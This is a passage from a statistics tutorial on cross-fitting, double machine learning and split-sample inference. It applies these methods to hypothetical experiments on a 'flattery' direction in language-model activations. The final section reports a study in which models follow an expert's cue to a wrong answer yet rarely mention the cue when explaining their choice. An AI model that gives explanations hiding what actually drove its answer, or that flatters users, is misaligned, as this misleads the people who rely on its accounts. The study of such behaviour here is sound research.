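A naive approach is to estimate $m$, subtract the estimate from $Y$ and regress the result on $D$. If the estimate of $m$ is off by $a(X)$, the estimate of $\theta$ is off by an amount proportional to the average of $a(X)D$. An error of 0.1 in $m$ can therefore cause an error of about 0.1 in $\theta$.

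With residuals on both sides, let $\hat{\ell}$ be off by $a(X)$ and $\hat{r}$ by $b(X)$, and write $V = D - r(X)$. The regression looks for the $\theta$ at which the average of $\tilde{D}(\tilde{Y} - \theta\tilde{D})$ is zero. Because of the cross-fitting, $a$ and $b$ are fixed functions as far as the held-out jobs are concerned, so at the true $\theta$ this average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V - b)(\varepsilon - a + \theta b)\big] = \mathbb{E}[ab] - \theta\,\mathbb{E}[b^2].$$

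The terms with a single error vanish because $V$ and $\varepsilon$ average zero among jobs with the same $X$. Only products of two errors are left, and if each error is about 0.1, a product is about 0.01. Statisticians call this insensitivity to single errors Neyman orthogonality.

It also explains how accurate the two models must be. The random error in $\hat{\theta}$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, and the bias must shrink faster for confidence intervals to be right in large samples. If $a$ and $b$ each shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. This is a lenient standard, since an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ takes sixteen times as much data to halve. In a randomised experiment the analyst knows $r$ exactly, so $b$ is zero and $\hat{\ell}$ only has to converge to the truth, however slowly.

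### The restriction that cross-fitting removes

There is one more term to control, a scaled sum of random errors multiplied by prediction errors:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_i V_i\, a(X_i)$$

With separate samples this is easy. Since $a$ is fixed, each product has mean zero, and the variance of the sum is about the variance of $V$ times the average of $a^2$. The variance of the sum therefore goes to zero as the model improves.

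Without splitting, $a$ depends on the same $V_i$ that multiply it. The classical solution was to bound the sum for the worst function that the learning method could have returned. This works only if the set of possible functions is not too complex, which is called a Donsker condition. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that this condition excludes even linear regression when the number of predictors grows with the sample size.

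They compare the two approaches for the lasso, a regression method that keeps only some of the variables. Suppose $s_Y$ variables matter for the outcome and $s_D$ for the treatment. Ignoring logarithms, the theory requires $s_Y^2 + s_D^2$ to be much smaller than $N$ without splitting, but only $s_Y s_D$ to be much smaller than $N$ with it. For example, with 10,000 cases, $s_Y = 200$ and $s_D = 5$, the first quantity is 40,025 and the second is 1,000. (The conditions describe growing samples, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

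The accuracy requirement remains, and it may be hard to meet. According to Ahrens and colleagues, no known method reaches the $n^{-1/4}$ rate for an arbitrary function of many variables. Proofs for particular methods assume some structure, such as smoothness or dependence on only a few variables, and many don't apply to the default settings people use. Such a proof exists for random forests, but only for honest trees and under further conditions.

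The researcher with the 300 prompts can't apply these theorems directly, because her calculation is not orthogonal. She takes the dot product of an estimated gradient with the model's movement, so any error in the gradient directly affects the answer. Splitting was enough only because her gradient was a plain average, whose errors cancel over repeated samples. If she instead estimated a direction with a heavily smoothed classifier, its systematic error would bias her result however she divided the prompts.

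### When two estimates multiply

The product $ab$ causes a further problem if both models learn from the same examples. Newey and Robins (2018), in *Cross-Fitting and Fast Remainder Rates for Semiparametric Estimation*, studied this problem for the average covariance between $D$ and $Y$ among cases with the same $X$. This covariance is closely related to $\theta$, and we can estimate it by averaging $\tilde{D}_i\tilde{Y}_i$ over held-out cases.

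Suppose the training folds happen to contain a few cases in which $D$ and $Y$ are both unusually high for their $X$. Both models will then predict too high for similar cases. The errors have the same sign, so their product is positive, and it stays in the average although neither model has seen the held-out cases. Newey and Robins call this nonlinearity bias. If each model is a regression with $K$ terms, trained on the same $n$ examples with noise of constant size, the average gains an extra term of about

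$$\frac{c\,K}{n},$$

where $c$ is the true covariance. With 100 terms and 1,000 training examples, the estimate would be about 10% too high.

Double cross-fitting removes the extra term. The analyst trains the model for $D$ on one subsample and the model for $Y$ on a second, and computes the residuals on a third. The noise in one model is then independent of the noise in the other, so the products of the two noises cancel on average, but the product of the models' systematic errors remains.

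The extra term has the same form as $d\,s^2/n$, the inflation that the flattery researcher gets when she estimates her gradient on her training prompts. Both terms come from multiplying two estimates that contain the same noise. The model for $D$ corresponds to the estimate from G, the model for $Y$ to the movement from P, and the held-out cases to T. Newey and Robins extend the rule to any estimator that contains powers of an estimated function, replacing each power with a product of estimates from different subsamples. The cross-validated distance between two activation patterns replaces a square in the same way.

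They found, to their surprise, that the single cross-fit version of this estimator can do worse than a simpler formula, which estimates the covariance by averaging $D_i\tilde{Y}_i$. The simpler formula needs only one fitted model, so it has no product of two models' errors. In theory, the error left by the more elaborate formula can shrink more slowly than that of the simpler one, unless the analyst fits each model on separate data.

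The drawback of double cross-fitting is that each model learns from less than half of the examples. This doesn't affect the large-sample rates, but Newey and Robins warn that it could hurt in small samples and suggest averaging over several splits. *Machine learning for causal inference* (Zivich and Breskin, 2020) sets out a general procedure for double cross-fitting with machine learning and tests it in simulations.

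Separate samples also change how one should tune the models. McClean and Balakrishnan (2024), in *Double Cross-fit Doubly Robust Estimators*, smooth each function too little, which makes it noisier but less biased. The extra noise is worth accepting if it is independent between the two functions and only their biases multiply. In their simulations, this estimator reached the best possible precision in cases where ordinary cross-fitting failed. Their strongest results assume that the true functions are smooth. Without such assumptions, ordinary cross-fitting already has good guarantees.

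### Which folds can the fitted models share?

Software makes the difference between ordinary and double cross-fitting easy to miss. Peyrot and Petit wrote their crossfit package for the programming language R, and it offers three ways of allocating folds. All three keep the fold used for the final calculation away from every fitted model. They differ in whether the fitted models can share training data with each other:

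| Mode | Training folds, if fold 1 is for the final calculation | In the flattery experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "overlap" | both models may use folds 2–5 | G and P may be the same prompts, T is separate |
| "disjoint" | for example, folds 2–3 for one model and 4–5 for the other | G, P and T are all separate |
| "independence" | as "disjoint", and any earlier step that both models rely on is fitted twice, on different folds | G and P do not share a learned preparation step either |

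The standard form of double machine learning corresponds to "overlap", so a researcher can rotate the folds correctly and report that she cross-fitted without having kept G apart from P.

The "independence" mode would matter if, for example, she first learned a filter that removes off-topic prompts and applied it to both G and P. Under "disjoint" she could fit the filter once, and its quirks would affect both sets. Fitting a separate filter for each set avoids this shared influence but may require more folds.

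Peyrot and Petit think double cross-fitting (which uses three subsamples, despite its name) and related methods with other names share the principle that models should be trained on separate data if their errors will be multiplied together. They say it is still unclear when this helps in samples of ordinary size.

### Does cross-fitting help in samples of ordinary size?

The theorems describe what happens as samples grow without limit, so simulations are needed to see what happens with a thousand examples. Ahrens and colleagues simulated a problem with instruments, which are variables that influence the treatment but affect the outcome only through it. They generated 1,000 observations with 200 candidate instruments, only six of which predicted the treatment, and set the true treatment effect to zero. All their estimators used orthogonal formulas, so the comparison isolates the effect of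 splitting the data.

Without cross-fitting, boosted trees (a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees) gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals in 1,000 repetitions contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02 and 95.9% of the intervals contained the true value, but the estimates were almost three times as spread out. The standard linear method without splitting failed just as completely as the trees without cross-fitting, so the problem is not limited to modern machine learning. In a second simulation, which estimated average treatment effects, cross-fitting helped little unless it was combined with an orthogonal formula, and such a formula often failed when used alone.

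*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, compares many learning methods with and without cross-fitting. One set of simulations estimated a treatment effect from data with four confounders, variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. In the simple scenario, linear and logistic regression had the right form. In the complex scenario, the methods received only distorted versions of the confounders. The table shows the percentage of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect, with 1,200 observations and 200 repetitions.

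| Method | Simple: without → with cross-fitting | Complex: without → with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 96 → 96 | 5 → 5 |
| Random forest | 44 → 84 | 14 → 47 |
| Flexible ensemble of several methods | 85 → 95 | 44 → 69 |
| TabPFN | 94 → 98 | 86 → 93 |

Cross-fitting made no difference to the regressions, which are too rigid to memorise the data. In the complex scenario they converged on the wrong function, which held-out data can't correct. The random forest improved a lot, mostly because its confidence intervals became about twice as wide. Its bias in the complex scenario stayed at about 19% of the true effect. In this study, cross-fitting made the random forest's confidence intervals reflect its uncertainty better but did little to improve its estimate.

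TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of simulated tables, and it predicts from examples in its input without further training. With 1,200 observations it hardly needed cross-fitting, which made its intervals somewhat wider than necessary in the simple scenario. With 200 observations, cross-fitting raised the coverage of its intervals by 27.5 percentage points in the simple scenario and 41.5 in the complex one. Without cross-fitting, the model had largely memorised who received the treatment. It ranked a treated person above an untreated one at least 95% of the time on the examples in its input, but only 70 to 72% of the time on held-out ones. The flattery experiment is more like this small-sample case because it has 100 prompts in each fold and thousands of numbers in each activation.

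Whether and how the data are split sometimes barely matters. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, used real data on 1,566 people to estimate how much weight people gain when they stop smoking. Karim applied two doubly robust formulas, which combine a model of the treatment with a model of the outcome, each without splitting, with ordinary cross-fitting and with double cross-fitting. After repeated splits, all six estimates lay between 3.32 and 3.39 kg. The true figure is unknown, so this agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. It was also a favourable case, because the people who quit closely resembled those who didn't. In a study of job training, the estimates diverged sharply because the two groups had little in common, and splitting can't make up for a lack of comparable people.

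## How is a three-way cross-fit carried out?

The researcher makes most of her decisions before she sees any test result. The steps below describe the flattery experiment, and only the details would change for a gradient, a curvature or a subspace.

1. Write down the claim and the statistic that will test it. She claims that the model becomes more inclined to agree where training pushes its activations further along her direction, and her statistic is the correlation across prompts.
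2. Choose the unit to split. Here it is a prompt together with both of its replies.
3. Shuffle the units and divide them into three folds.
4. Estimate the geometry on G, and choose the layer, the scale and the sign there too.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on P.
6. Write down what the claim predicts for T.
7. Measure the effect on T and compute the statistic.
8. Exchange the jobs and repeat from step 4, until each fold has done each job.
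9. Average the three statistics. If the plan includes repetitions, go back to step 3 and shuffle again.

In pseudocode:

```
fix the claim, the statistic, the controls and the number of repetitions R

for r = 1 to R:
    shuffle the prompts and divide them into folds F[0], F[1], F[2]
    for k = 0 to 2:
        G = F[k]
        P = F[(k + 1) mod 3]
        T = F[(k + 2) mod 3]

        direction = estimate(G)            # choose layer, scale and sign here
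        tuned = fine_tune(copy(original), P)

        shift = movement along direction, for each prompt in T
        save shift
        rise = change in probability of agreeing, for each prompt in T
        result[r, k] = correlation(shift, rise)

        for each control direction c:
            control[c, r, k] = correlation(movement along c, rise)

    average[r] = mean of result[r, 0], result[r, 1], result[r, 2]

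report the mean of average[1] ... average[R], and every result[r, k]
```

Karim rotates three folds in the same way for double cross-fitting, with the two fitted models in place of G and P.

### The unit and the size of the folds

The researcher splits the data by prompt rather than by reply because the two replies to a question share a topic and most of their wording. Paraphrases of a question should go in the same part for the same reason.

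With a single split, a larger G gives her a better estimate of the direction but leaves fewer prompts to test it on. In the earlier example, activations have 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1. With 100 prompts in G, noise adds about 82 to the squared distance between the two averages. If the true squared distance is also 82, the cosine between her estimated direction and the true one is about 0.71. It would be 0.58 with 50 prompts and 0.77 with 150.

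Suppose also that the true direction would give a correlation of 0.5, and that her correlation shrinks in proportion to the cosine. (This holds if the shifts vary equally in all directions, which is a simplification.) If she keeps 100 prompts for P, she can divide the other 200 in several ways:

| Prompts in G | Prompts in T | Expected correlation | Correlation ÷ its standard error under no effect |
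|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.39 | 2.7 |

The last row has the best direction of the three but the weakest test. She needs about 85 test prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the 5% level, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) also recommends using this kind of power calculation to choose training and test sample sizes.

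Rotation relaxes the trade-off, because every prompt is eventually used in T, whatever the size of the folds. She could make six folds of 50 and give three to G, two to P and one to T. Each direction would then come from 150 prompts instead of 100, but testing all 300 prompts would take six fine-tuning runs instead of three.

Adding folds has diminishing returns. In ordinary cross-fitting, going from two folds to ten raises the share of the data available for fitting from 50% to 90%, but going from ten to twenty raises it only to 95% (Fava, 2025, *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*). Fava recommends a small number of folds, partly because the large-sample theory may describe the results poorly when there are many.

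Dividing the data three ways can increase error in small samples. Karim ran a simulation on 747 children with known true effects. Double cross-fitting trained each model on 249 children and had a typical error of 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for ordinary cross-fitting, which trained each model on about 598. Karim does not attribute the difference to the smaller training sets, because the number of folds also changed, but some loss of accuracy is likely with three folds of 100.

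### Making the choices inside G

Suppose the model has 32 layers and the researcher doesn't know which to use. She can divide the 100 prompts in G into five parts, compute a direction for each layer on four of them, and check how well each direction sorts the replies in the fifth. After holding out each part in turn, she picks the best layer and recomputes that layer's direction on all of G. She repeats the search in every run.

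This finds the layer that best separates the replies, which may not be the layer that best predicts the effect of fine-tuning. To find the best predictor, she would have to run a small version of the whole experiment within G, fine-tuning on some of its prompts and testing on others. A hundred prompts are hardly enough for that, so she might do better to choose the layer beforehand, using a study based on other data.

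Small constants should also be computed from G. Giesecke and colleagues test whether a model relies on an input feature by replacing the feature with a typical value and seeing whether the errors grow. They take the typical value from the training data. Similarly, if the researcher subtracts an average activation or divides by a standard deviation before computing her direction, she should compute both from G and apply them unchanged to T.

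Step 6 is needed because "the direction matters" could mean a positive correlation, a negative one, or a large average shift. It is easy to skip because the prediction seems obvious once the direction exists. She can compute and save the shift for each prompt in T before looking at how the probability of agreeing changed.

### Signs and bases that differ between folds

A difference between averages has a definite sign, since "agreeing minus correcting" always points towards agreeing, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and the opposite direction fits equally well, so the software may return either. If three runs found the same component but one returned it backwards, the correlations might be 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4, which would average 0.13 instead of 0.4.

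She can fix the direction's sign with a rule that uses only G, for example that agreeing replies must score higher on average. She must not choose the sign to make the correlation on T positive. With 100 test prompts, a useless direction gives a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, and always making it positive would raise the average from 0 to 0.08.

Components can also rotate. If the first two explain almost the same amount of variation, a few different prompts may be enough to swap or mix them. "The second component predicts flattery" would then be a different hypothesis in each run. The subspace that the two components span is usually more stable, so she can use a statistic that depends only on the subspace. Let the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ be the components, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The length of the part of an activation that lies in the subspace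 is $\lVert \mathbf{U}^\top \mathbf{h} \rVert$. Rotating the components replaces $\mathbf{U}$ with $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{Q}$, where $\mathbf{Q}$ is a rotation, and

$$\lVert (\mathbf{U}\mathbf{Q})^\top \mathbf{h} \rVert = \lVert \mathbf{Q}^\top \mathbf{U}^\top \mathbf{h} \rVert = \lVert \mathbf{U}^\top \mathbf{h} \rVert,$$

because a rotation does not change lengths.

If she needs the components individually, she can rotate those from every run to match a reference computed from prompts outside the 300. Matching run 2's components to run 1's would leak a little of the test data into the hypothesis, because run 1 computed its components on the first fold, which is the test set in run 2.

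It is simpler for her to compute the statistic within each run and average only the statistics. If she averaged the directions first, the resulting direction would depend on all 300 prompts, leaving none to test it on.

Pooling the test results before computing the correlation can also be misleading. Suppose fine-tuning changed the model more in run 3 than in run 1, making both the shifts and the changes in agreement larger for every prompt. The pooled data would show a positive correlation even if there was none within either run. Fava's theory covers both averaging the results of the runs and solving for one answer from all of them, but does not establish which is better in general. For a plain mean over folds of equal size, the two methods give the same number.

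### Controls

A correlation of 0.3 means little if most directions would give 0.3. The researcher therefore draws, say, 1,000 random directions of the same length as hers and evaluates them using the same folds, fine-tuned models and test prompts. This takes little compute, because she can reuse stored activations and compute only new dot products.

Random directions can be too easy to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and a random direction mostly misses those. Shuffled labels make a harder control. For each prompt in G, she tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the labels "agreeing" and "correcting". Then she computes the direction as before, including the search for a layer. Searching 32 layers for the real direction but using a fixed layer for the control would give the real one an unfair advantage.

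Shuffling the labels only in G lets her reuse the fine-tuned models. Within one run this gives a sound comparison, because G shares no prompts with P or T. For the average of three runs it is only approximate, because each fold also serves as P and T in the other runs, with its real labels. Shuffling the labels of all 300 prompts before the experiment would avoid this, but she would have to fine-tune again for every shuffle, and she would be testing the broader hypothesis that the labels mean nothing at all.

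### Why the spread of the runs is not a standard error

The results of the three runs aren't independent, because they came from the same 300 prompts. Dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{3}$ therefore doesn't give a valid standard error.

The gradient example shows the size of the mistake. The researcher takes one small step on P and measures the fall in loss on T. Apart from the learning rate, the result is the dot product of the gradients from P and T. Her three runs therefore give

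$$\hat{\mathbf{g}}_2 \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_3, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{g}}_3 \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_1, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{g}}_1 \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_2,$$

where the subscripts are the folds. Each gradient appears in two of the three. With 10,000 examples per fold and a true value of 1, each result has a standard deviation of about 0.017, and any two have a correlation of one third. The average of the three has a standard deviation of about 0.013. The formula gives about 0.008.

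Adding the three remaining assignments would give her the same three numbers again, because $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_3 \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_2$ equals $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_2 \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_3$. The formula would then give about 0.005, although she would have learned nothing new.

Reshuffling and repeating has the same drawback. The spread between repetitions shows how much the result depends on the shuffle, not how much it would change with new prompts. Dividing that spread by the square root of the number of repetitions gives a figure that falls towards zero as she adds repetitions, even though she still has only 300 prompts.

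### A central limit theorem for split samples

Fava proved that split-sample estimates follow a normal distribution in large samples and worked out how their variance depends on the way the data are split. The theorem covers averages, regressions and many other statistics. It is stated for data split between two uses, fitting and testing. A three-way cross-fit has this form if G and P are counted together as fitting data, because two thirds of the prompts produce a direction and a fine-tuned model, and the remaining third tests them.

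The variance is that of an estimate tested on all $n$ examples, multiplied by a factor. If each split uses a fraction $\pi$ of the data for testing and one draws $M$ separate random splits, the factor is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1}{\pi} + M - 1\right).$$

It is 1 for cross-fitting with any fixed number of folds and repetitions. The next table applies this to the flattery experiment, where $\pi$ is one third. The last column gives Fava's ratings of how closely two researchers would agree if they split the same data differently.

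| Design | Fine-tuning runs | Variance factor | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 1 | 3 | low |
| Three random splits | 3 | 1.67 | better than one split |
| One rotation | 3 | 1 | medium |
| 30 random splits | 30 | 1.07 | high |
| Ten rotations | 30 | 1 | high |

Rotating the folds and drawing three random splits both take three fine-tuning runs, but rotating gives confidence intervals about 23% narrower, because random splits test some prompts several times and others never.

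The theorem places no limit on how complicated the fitted model is. It mainly requires the model to converge to some limit as the sample grows, however slowly and whether or not that limit is the truth. This requirement is much weaker than that of double machine learning, but the conclusion is also weaker, because the interval covers only the average performance of the particular directions and models she fitted, not of those a colleague might get from other prompts.

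Fava tried the method on a dataset about as large as hers, with 319 households in Accra, Ghana, 22 of which were below the poverty line thirteen years after the first survey. A random forest used the first survey to predict which households would be poor. Averaged over very many three-fold rotations, 12.2% of the households in the third with the highest predicted risk were poor, against 4.6% in the third with the lowest. The p-value for the difference was 0.023. A more cautious method, which doubles the median of the p-values from the test folds, gave 0.228. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 15 percentage points, so the evidence is weak even by the more powerful method.

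### When the usual standard error is too small

The fitted object may not converge, as the standard error requires, when there is no real difference to find. If agreeing and correcting replies did not differ inside the model, the researcher's direction would be pure noise scaled to length one, and it would point a different way in every fold, however many prompts she had. The standard error is therefore least trustworthy when the replies do not differ, which is the hypothesis she most wants to rule out.

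A similar problem arises when comparing two models that make nearly the same predictions. Most of what they have in common cancels, and the small remaining difference may be mostly accidental. In *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, Fava (2026) studied two-fold cross-fitting in such cases. Suppose both folds contain the same accidental pattern. A model that learns it from either fold will do well on the other. If the folds contain opposite patterns, both models will do badly. The two results therefore tend to rise and fall together, so averaging them removes less noise than it would if they were independent.

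The estimate can still follow a normal distribution, but the standard error has to include the correlation $\hat\rho$ between the folds:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_1^2 + \hat\sigma_2^2 + 2\hat\rho\,\hat\sigma_1\hat\sigma_2}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma_1$ and $\hat\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the individual test scores for the two fitted models, and $n$ is the total number of examples. The usual formula sets $\hat\rho$ to zero. Fava instead estimates it by repeatedly drawing a random half of each fold and fitting a new model to each half. The procedure then scores each new model on the other fold and compares its scores on the half that trained the other new model with its scores on the remaining half. If these differences tend to have the same sign for both models, $\hat\rho$ is positive.

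The simulations compared a random forest or a neural network with a simple average on an outcome that was pure noise. Intervals that ignored the correlation should have contained the true difference 95% of the time but did so only 85.5% to 92.75% of the time. With the correction, they did so 94.2% to 95.8% of the time. We would expect 85.5% coverage if the true standard error were about a third larger than the reported one.

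The correction used 500 rounds of refitting. This takes little compute for directions, but fine-tuning a large model a thousand times to get one standard error is impractical. The theorem also assumes that changing one training example mainly affects predictions for similar examples. This is plausible for a random forest, but when a model has only a few parameters, one example can affect every prediction, and the estimate may not be normally distributed. A difference between two averages seems closer to that case, since moving one prompt out of G shifts the whole direction and changes the score of every test prompt.

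The researcher can get around this by comparing her result with the results from the shuffled labels, or by computing an ordinary p-value within each run, where G and P are fixed and the test prompts are independent. Doubling the median of these p-values gives a valid overall p-value however the runs depend on each other, though this method may miss a real effect.

### How much one random split can matter

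Karim's six estimates of the weight gained by quitting smoking, each a median over 100 splits, were all about 3.4 kg. Estimates from single splits varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 kg for ordinary cross-fitting and 0.14 kg for double cross-fitting. Changing the formula while keeping the same folds moved the estimate by at most 0.01 kg. On a typical single split, the six estimates differed by up to 0.15 kg, about twice the range of the medians.

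None of this would have changed the conclusion, since the confidence intervals for the split-based estimates were about 2 kg wide. But it could matter to someone who is comparing two methods or whose p-value is close to 0.05. A larger sample does not remove the problem. In a second dataset, with 5,735 hospital patients, Karim found that the choice of one arbitrary split could change the estimated effect of a heart catheter on mortality more than the choice among four split-based methods did.

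An analyst who is free to choose the split can also exploit the scatter. If single-split estimates have a standard deviation of 0.14 kg, the highest of ten will be about 0.2 kg above the centre on average. Adding repetitions until the p-value drops below 0.05 also exploits the scatter, but more slowly. Karim therefore fixed the number of repetitions in advance. Stopping once the average is stable is also acceptable, provided that the analyst writes the rule down beforehand and it doesn't depend on whether the result is favourable. The analyst also needs to choose between the mean and the median in advance, because the two differ when a few splits give extreme results.

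Fava (2025) offers a way to check whether the cross-fit has been repeated enough times. The method uses one set of splits to calculate how far the p-value might rise if another researcher split the same data again. If the p-value is 0.03 and the calculated rise is 0.01 at the 5% level, another researcher would have only about a 5% chance of getting a p-value above 0.04. For this measure, Fava suggests that the number of repetitions be at least a small fraction of the sample size, such as a tenth. With 300 prompts, that would be 30 repetitions, or 90 fine-tuning runs.

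If that is too many fine-tuning runs, the researcher can reuse the fine-tuned models. Each model was fine-tuned without 200 of the prompts, and she can divide those between G and T as many times as she likes without more training. All six assignments of the three folds therefore need only three fine-tuning runs. Redividing the prompts averages out the chance variation from which prompts land in G and T, but not from which land in P.

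### The 300 prompts, with invented numbers

All the results in this example are made up. The researcher decides on three folds of 100, five repetitions and the mean of the correlations. She predicts a positive correlation and writes down that she will regard anything below 0.2 as too weak to be useful. She lets each run choose its layer inside G. Her 15 fine-tuning runs give these correlations:

| Repetition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
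|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The overall average is 0.31. With a single split, she might have reported anything from 0.15 to 0.47. The averages of whole rotations vary much less, from 0.27 to 0.36.

For the standard error she uses the usual approximation for a correlation, with all 300 prompts:

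$$\frac{1 - 0.31^2}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.052$$

This gives a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.41. If she had treated the 15 correlations as independent, she would have divided their standard deviation of 0.099 by $\sqrt{15}$ and got a standard error of 0.026, half as large.

Of her 1,000 random directions, 5% score above 0.12. When she shuffles the labels 1,000 times, 5% of the shuffles score above 0.17 and only 2 reach the real result of 0.31. Counting the real result as one more shuffle gives a p-value of 3/1,001, or about 0.003. Doubling the median p-value of the 15 runs also gives about 0.003. She can claim that directions computed this way from 100 prompts predict part of what fine-tuning does to new prompts of the same kind. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation between prompts.

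She then tries a direction from a trained classifier in the same folds, and its average correlation is 0.33. The two directions are nearly identical, so she reports the difference of 0.02 in average correlation without saying that the classifier's direction is better.

### What a paper should report

A reader needs the following to judge a three-way cross-fit:

- The claim, the statistic and the predicted sign, and whether the researchers fixed them before measuring anything on T.
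- The unit they split, the number of units, and how many went into G, P and T in each run.
- Whether they rotated the jobs or divided the data once. If only some of the jobs changed hands, the paper should say which.
- Every choice they made with the help of data, such as the layer, the scale or the steering strength, and which set they used for it. If the chosen layer varied between runs, readers should see the choices.
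- The fine-tuning settings, and confirmation that each run started from the original model.
- The number of repetitions, when they decided on it, and the random seeds.
- The result of each run as well as the average, with the rule for combining them.
- How they fixed signs or matched components between folds.
- How they calculated the standard error, and whether it refers to the fitted directions or to a wider claim.
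- The full distribution of the control results, from the same folds and with the same searches.
- Any earlier look at the same examples, including pilot experiments that suggested the hypothesis.

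## How has splitting been used to test directions found inside language models?

A direction can support two claims. The first is that it can be used to read something out of the model, such as whether a reply flatters the user. Testing this means checking how well the direction sorts new activations. The second is that the model relies on whatever the direction measures. Testing this requires editing activations along the direction while the model runs, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes more than after a comparable edit along another direction. A direction can pass the first test and fail the second, and both tests need examples that were not used to find the direction.

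Studies that use a direction or subspace to forecast the effect of fine-tuning also need a path set. The first four studies below don't change the model's parameters, so they need only G and T. One of them rotates which data serve as G and which as T, and the other three split their data once.

### Does an explanation use what caused the answer?

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a model uses what caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a cue, a sentence in which a domain expert names a wrong option. With the cue, the three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they chose it, the models mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of explanations. An explanation can depend on the cue without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue in the models' activations.

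The study first divides 2,116 questions once, into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. For the smallest of the three main models, Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh used 40 development questions to work out the method and choose a layer, 60 selection questions to check that the frozen procedure ran properly, and 200 test questions for the result. A power calculation had called for at least 154 usable questions. In the development sample, 5 of the 40 had turned out to be unusable, so the test needed

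$$\frac{154}{1 - 5/40} = 176$$

questions, which Eftekharizadeh rounded up to 200 before opening the test set. The plan ruled out adding more if too few proved usable, but in the end 194 were. The same calculation gave 500 test questions for Qwen3-8B and 340 for Llama-3.2-3B.

Within each of these samples, Eftekharizadeh divides the questions into five folds and computes the direction for each fold from the questions in the other four. This cross-fitting separates the questions used to fit a direction from those used to test it. The larger design splits the data once, into development and test questions. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer using the development questions, so no test question influenced that choice.

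The cue can name any of up to seven options, so a single "cue direction" would not be enough. Eftekharizadeh ran each question twice, once with a cue naming a wrong option $X$ and once with a cue naming another wrong option $X'$, and subtracted one activation from the other. This cancels whatever belongs to the question itself:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \boldsymbol{\beta}_{X'} - \boldsymbol{\beta}_{X} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i$$

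Here $\boldsymbol{\beta}_X$ is the contribution of a cue that names option $X$, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i$ is noise. Least squares on four folds gives an estimate of each $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. The direction for a held-out question is the difference between the two relevant estimates, scaled to length one.

An earlier version used one direction for all questions. One question supplied 84% of the average, and the result on the held-out questions was slightly in the wrong direction, so Eftekharizadeh dropped that version before editing any activations.

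The cue could be read out very well from the replacement, which accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in the differences between held-out activations. To test whether the explanation depended on the direction, Eftekharizadeh edited the activation at the last token of the question and measured how the probabilities for the first word of the explanation changed. One edit erased the activation's component along the direction, and the other set that component to the value it has when the cue names $X'$. On the scale used, 1 means the edit had as much effect as actually changing the cue.

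| Model | Test questions | Variation explained (R²) | Effect of erasing (95% interval) | Effect of replacing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 0.94 | 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | −0.0002 (−0.0007 to 0.0003) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 340 | 0.95 | 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | 0.0000 (−0.0003 to 0.0003) |
| Qwen3-8B | 500 | 0.97 | 0.0000 (−0.0001 to 0.0001) | 0.0001 (0.0000 to 0.0002) |
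| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 340 | 0.94 | −0.0006 (−0.0013 to 0.0001) | 0.0005 (0.0002 to 0.0008) |

The largest effect in the table is 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. How easily the cue could be read out also did not predict how strongly it influenced the answer. It was about equally easy to read out of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but it raised the rate of the wrong answer by only 29.7 points in the 1B model, less than half the increase in the 3B model.

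### Two control directions that disagreed

Eftekharizadeh compared each effect with two controls, using the same folds and edits. The first was a random direction drawn to match the way activations vary at that layer. The second was a direction fitted by the same procedure after the option labels were shuffled separately for each training question. An effect counted as specific only if the ratio of the control's effect to it was below one half, even at the upper end of a 95% interval. Eftekharizadeh fixed this rule before the test and repeated the controls with three random seeds.

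In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing along the real direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing along the random one, with all three seeds. But erasing along the shuffled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so the real direction failed the test. A researcher who had compared it only with random directions would probably have reported a success.

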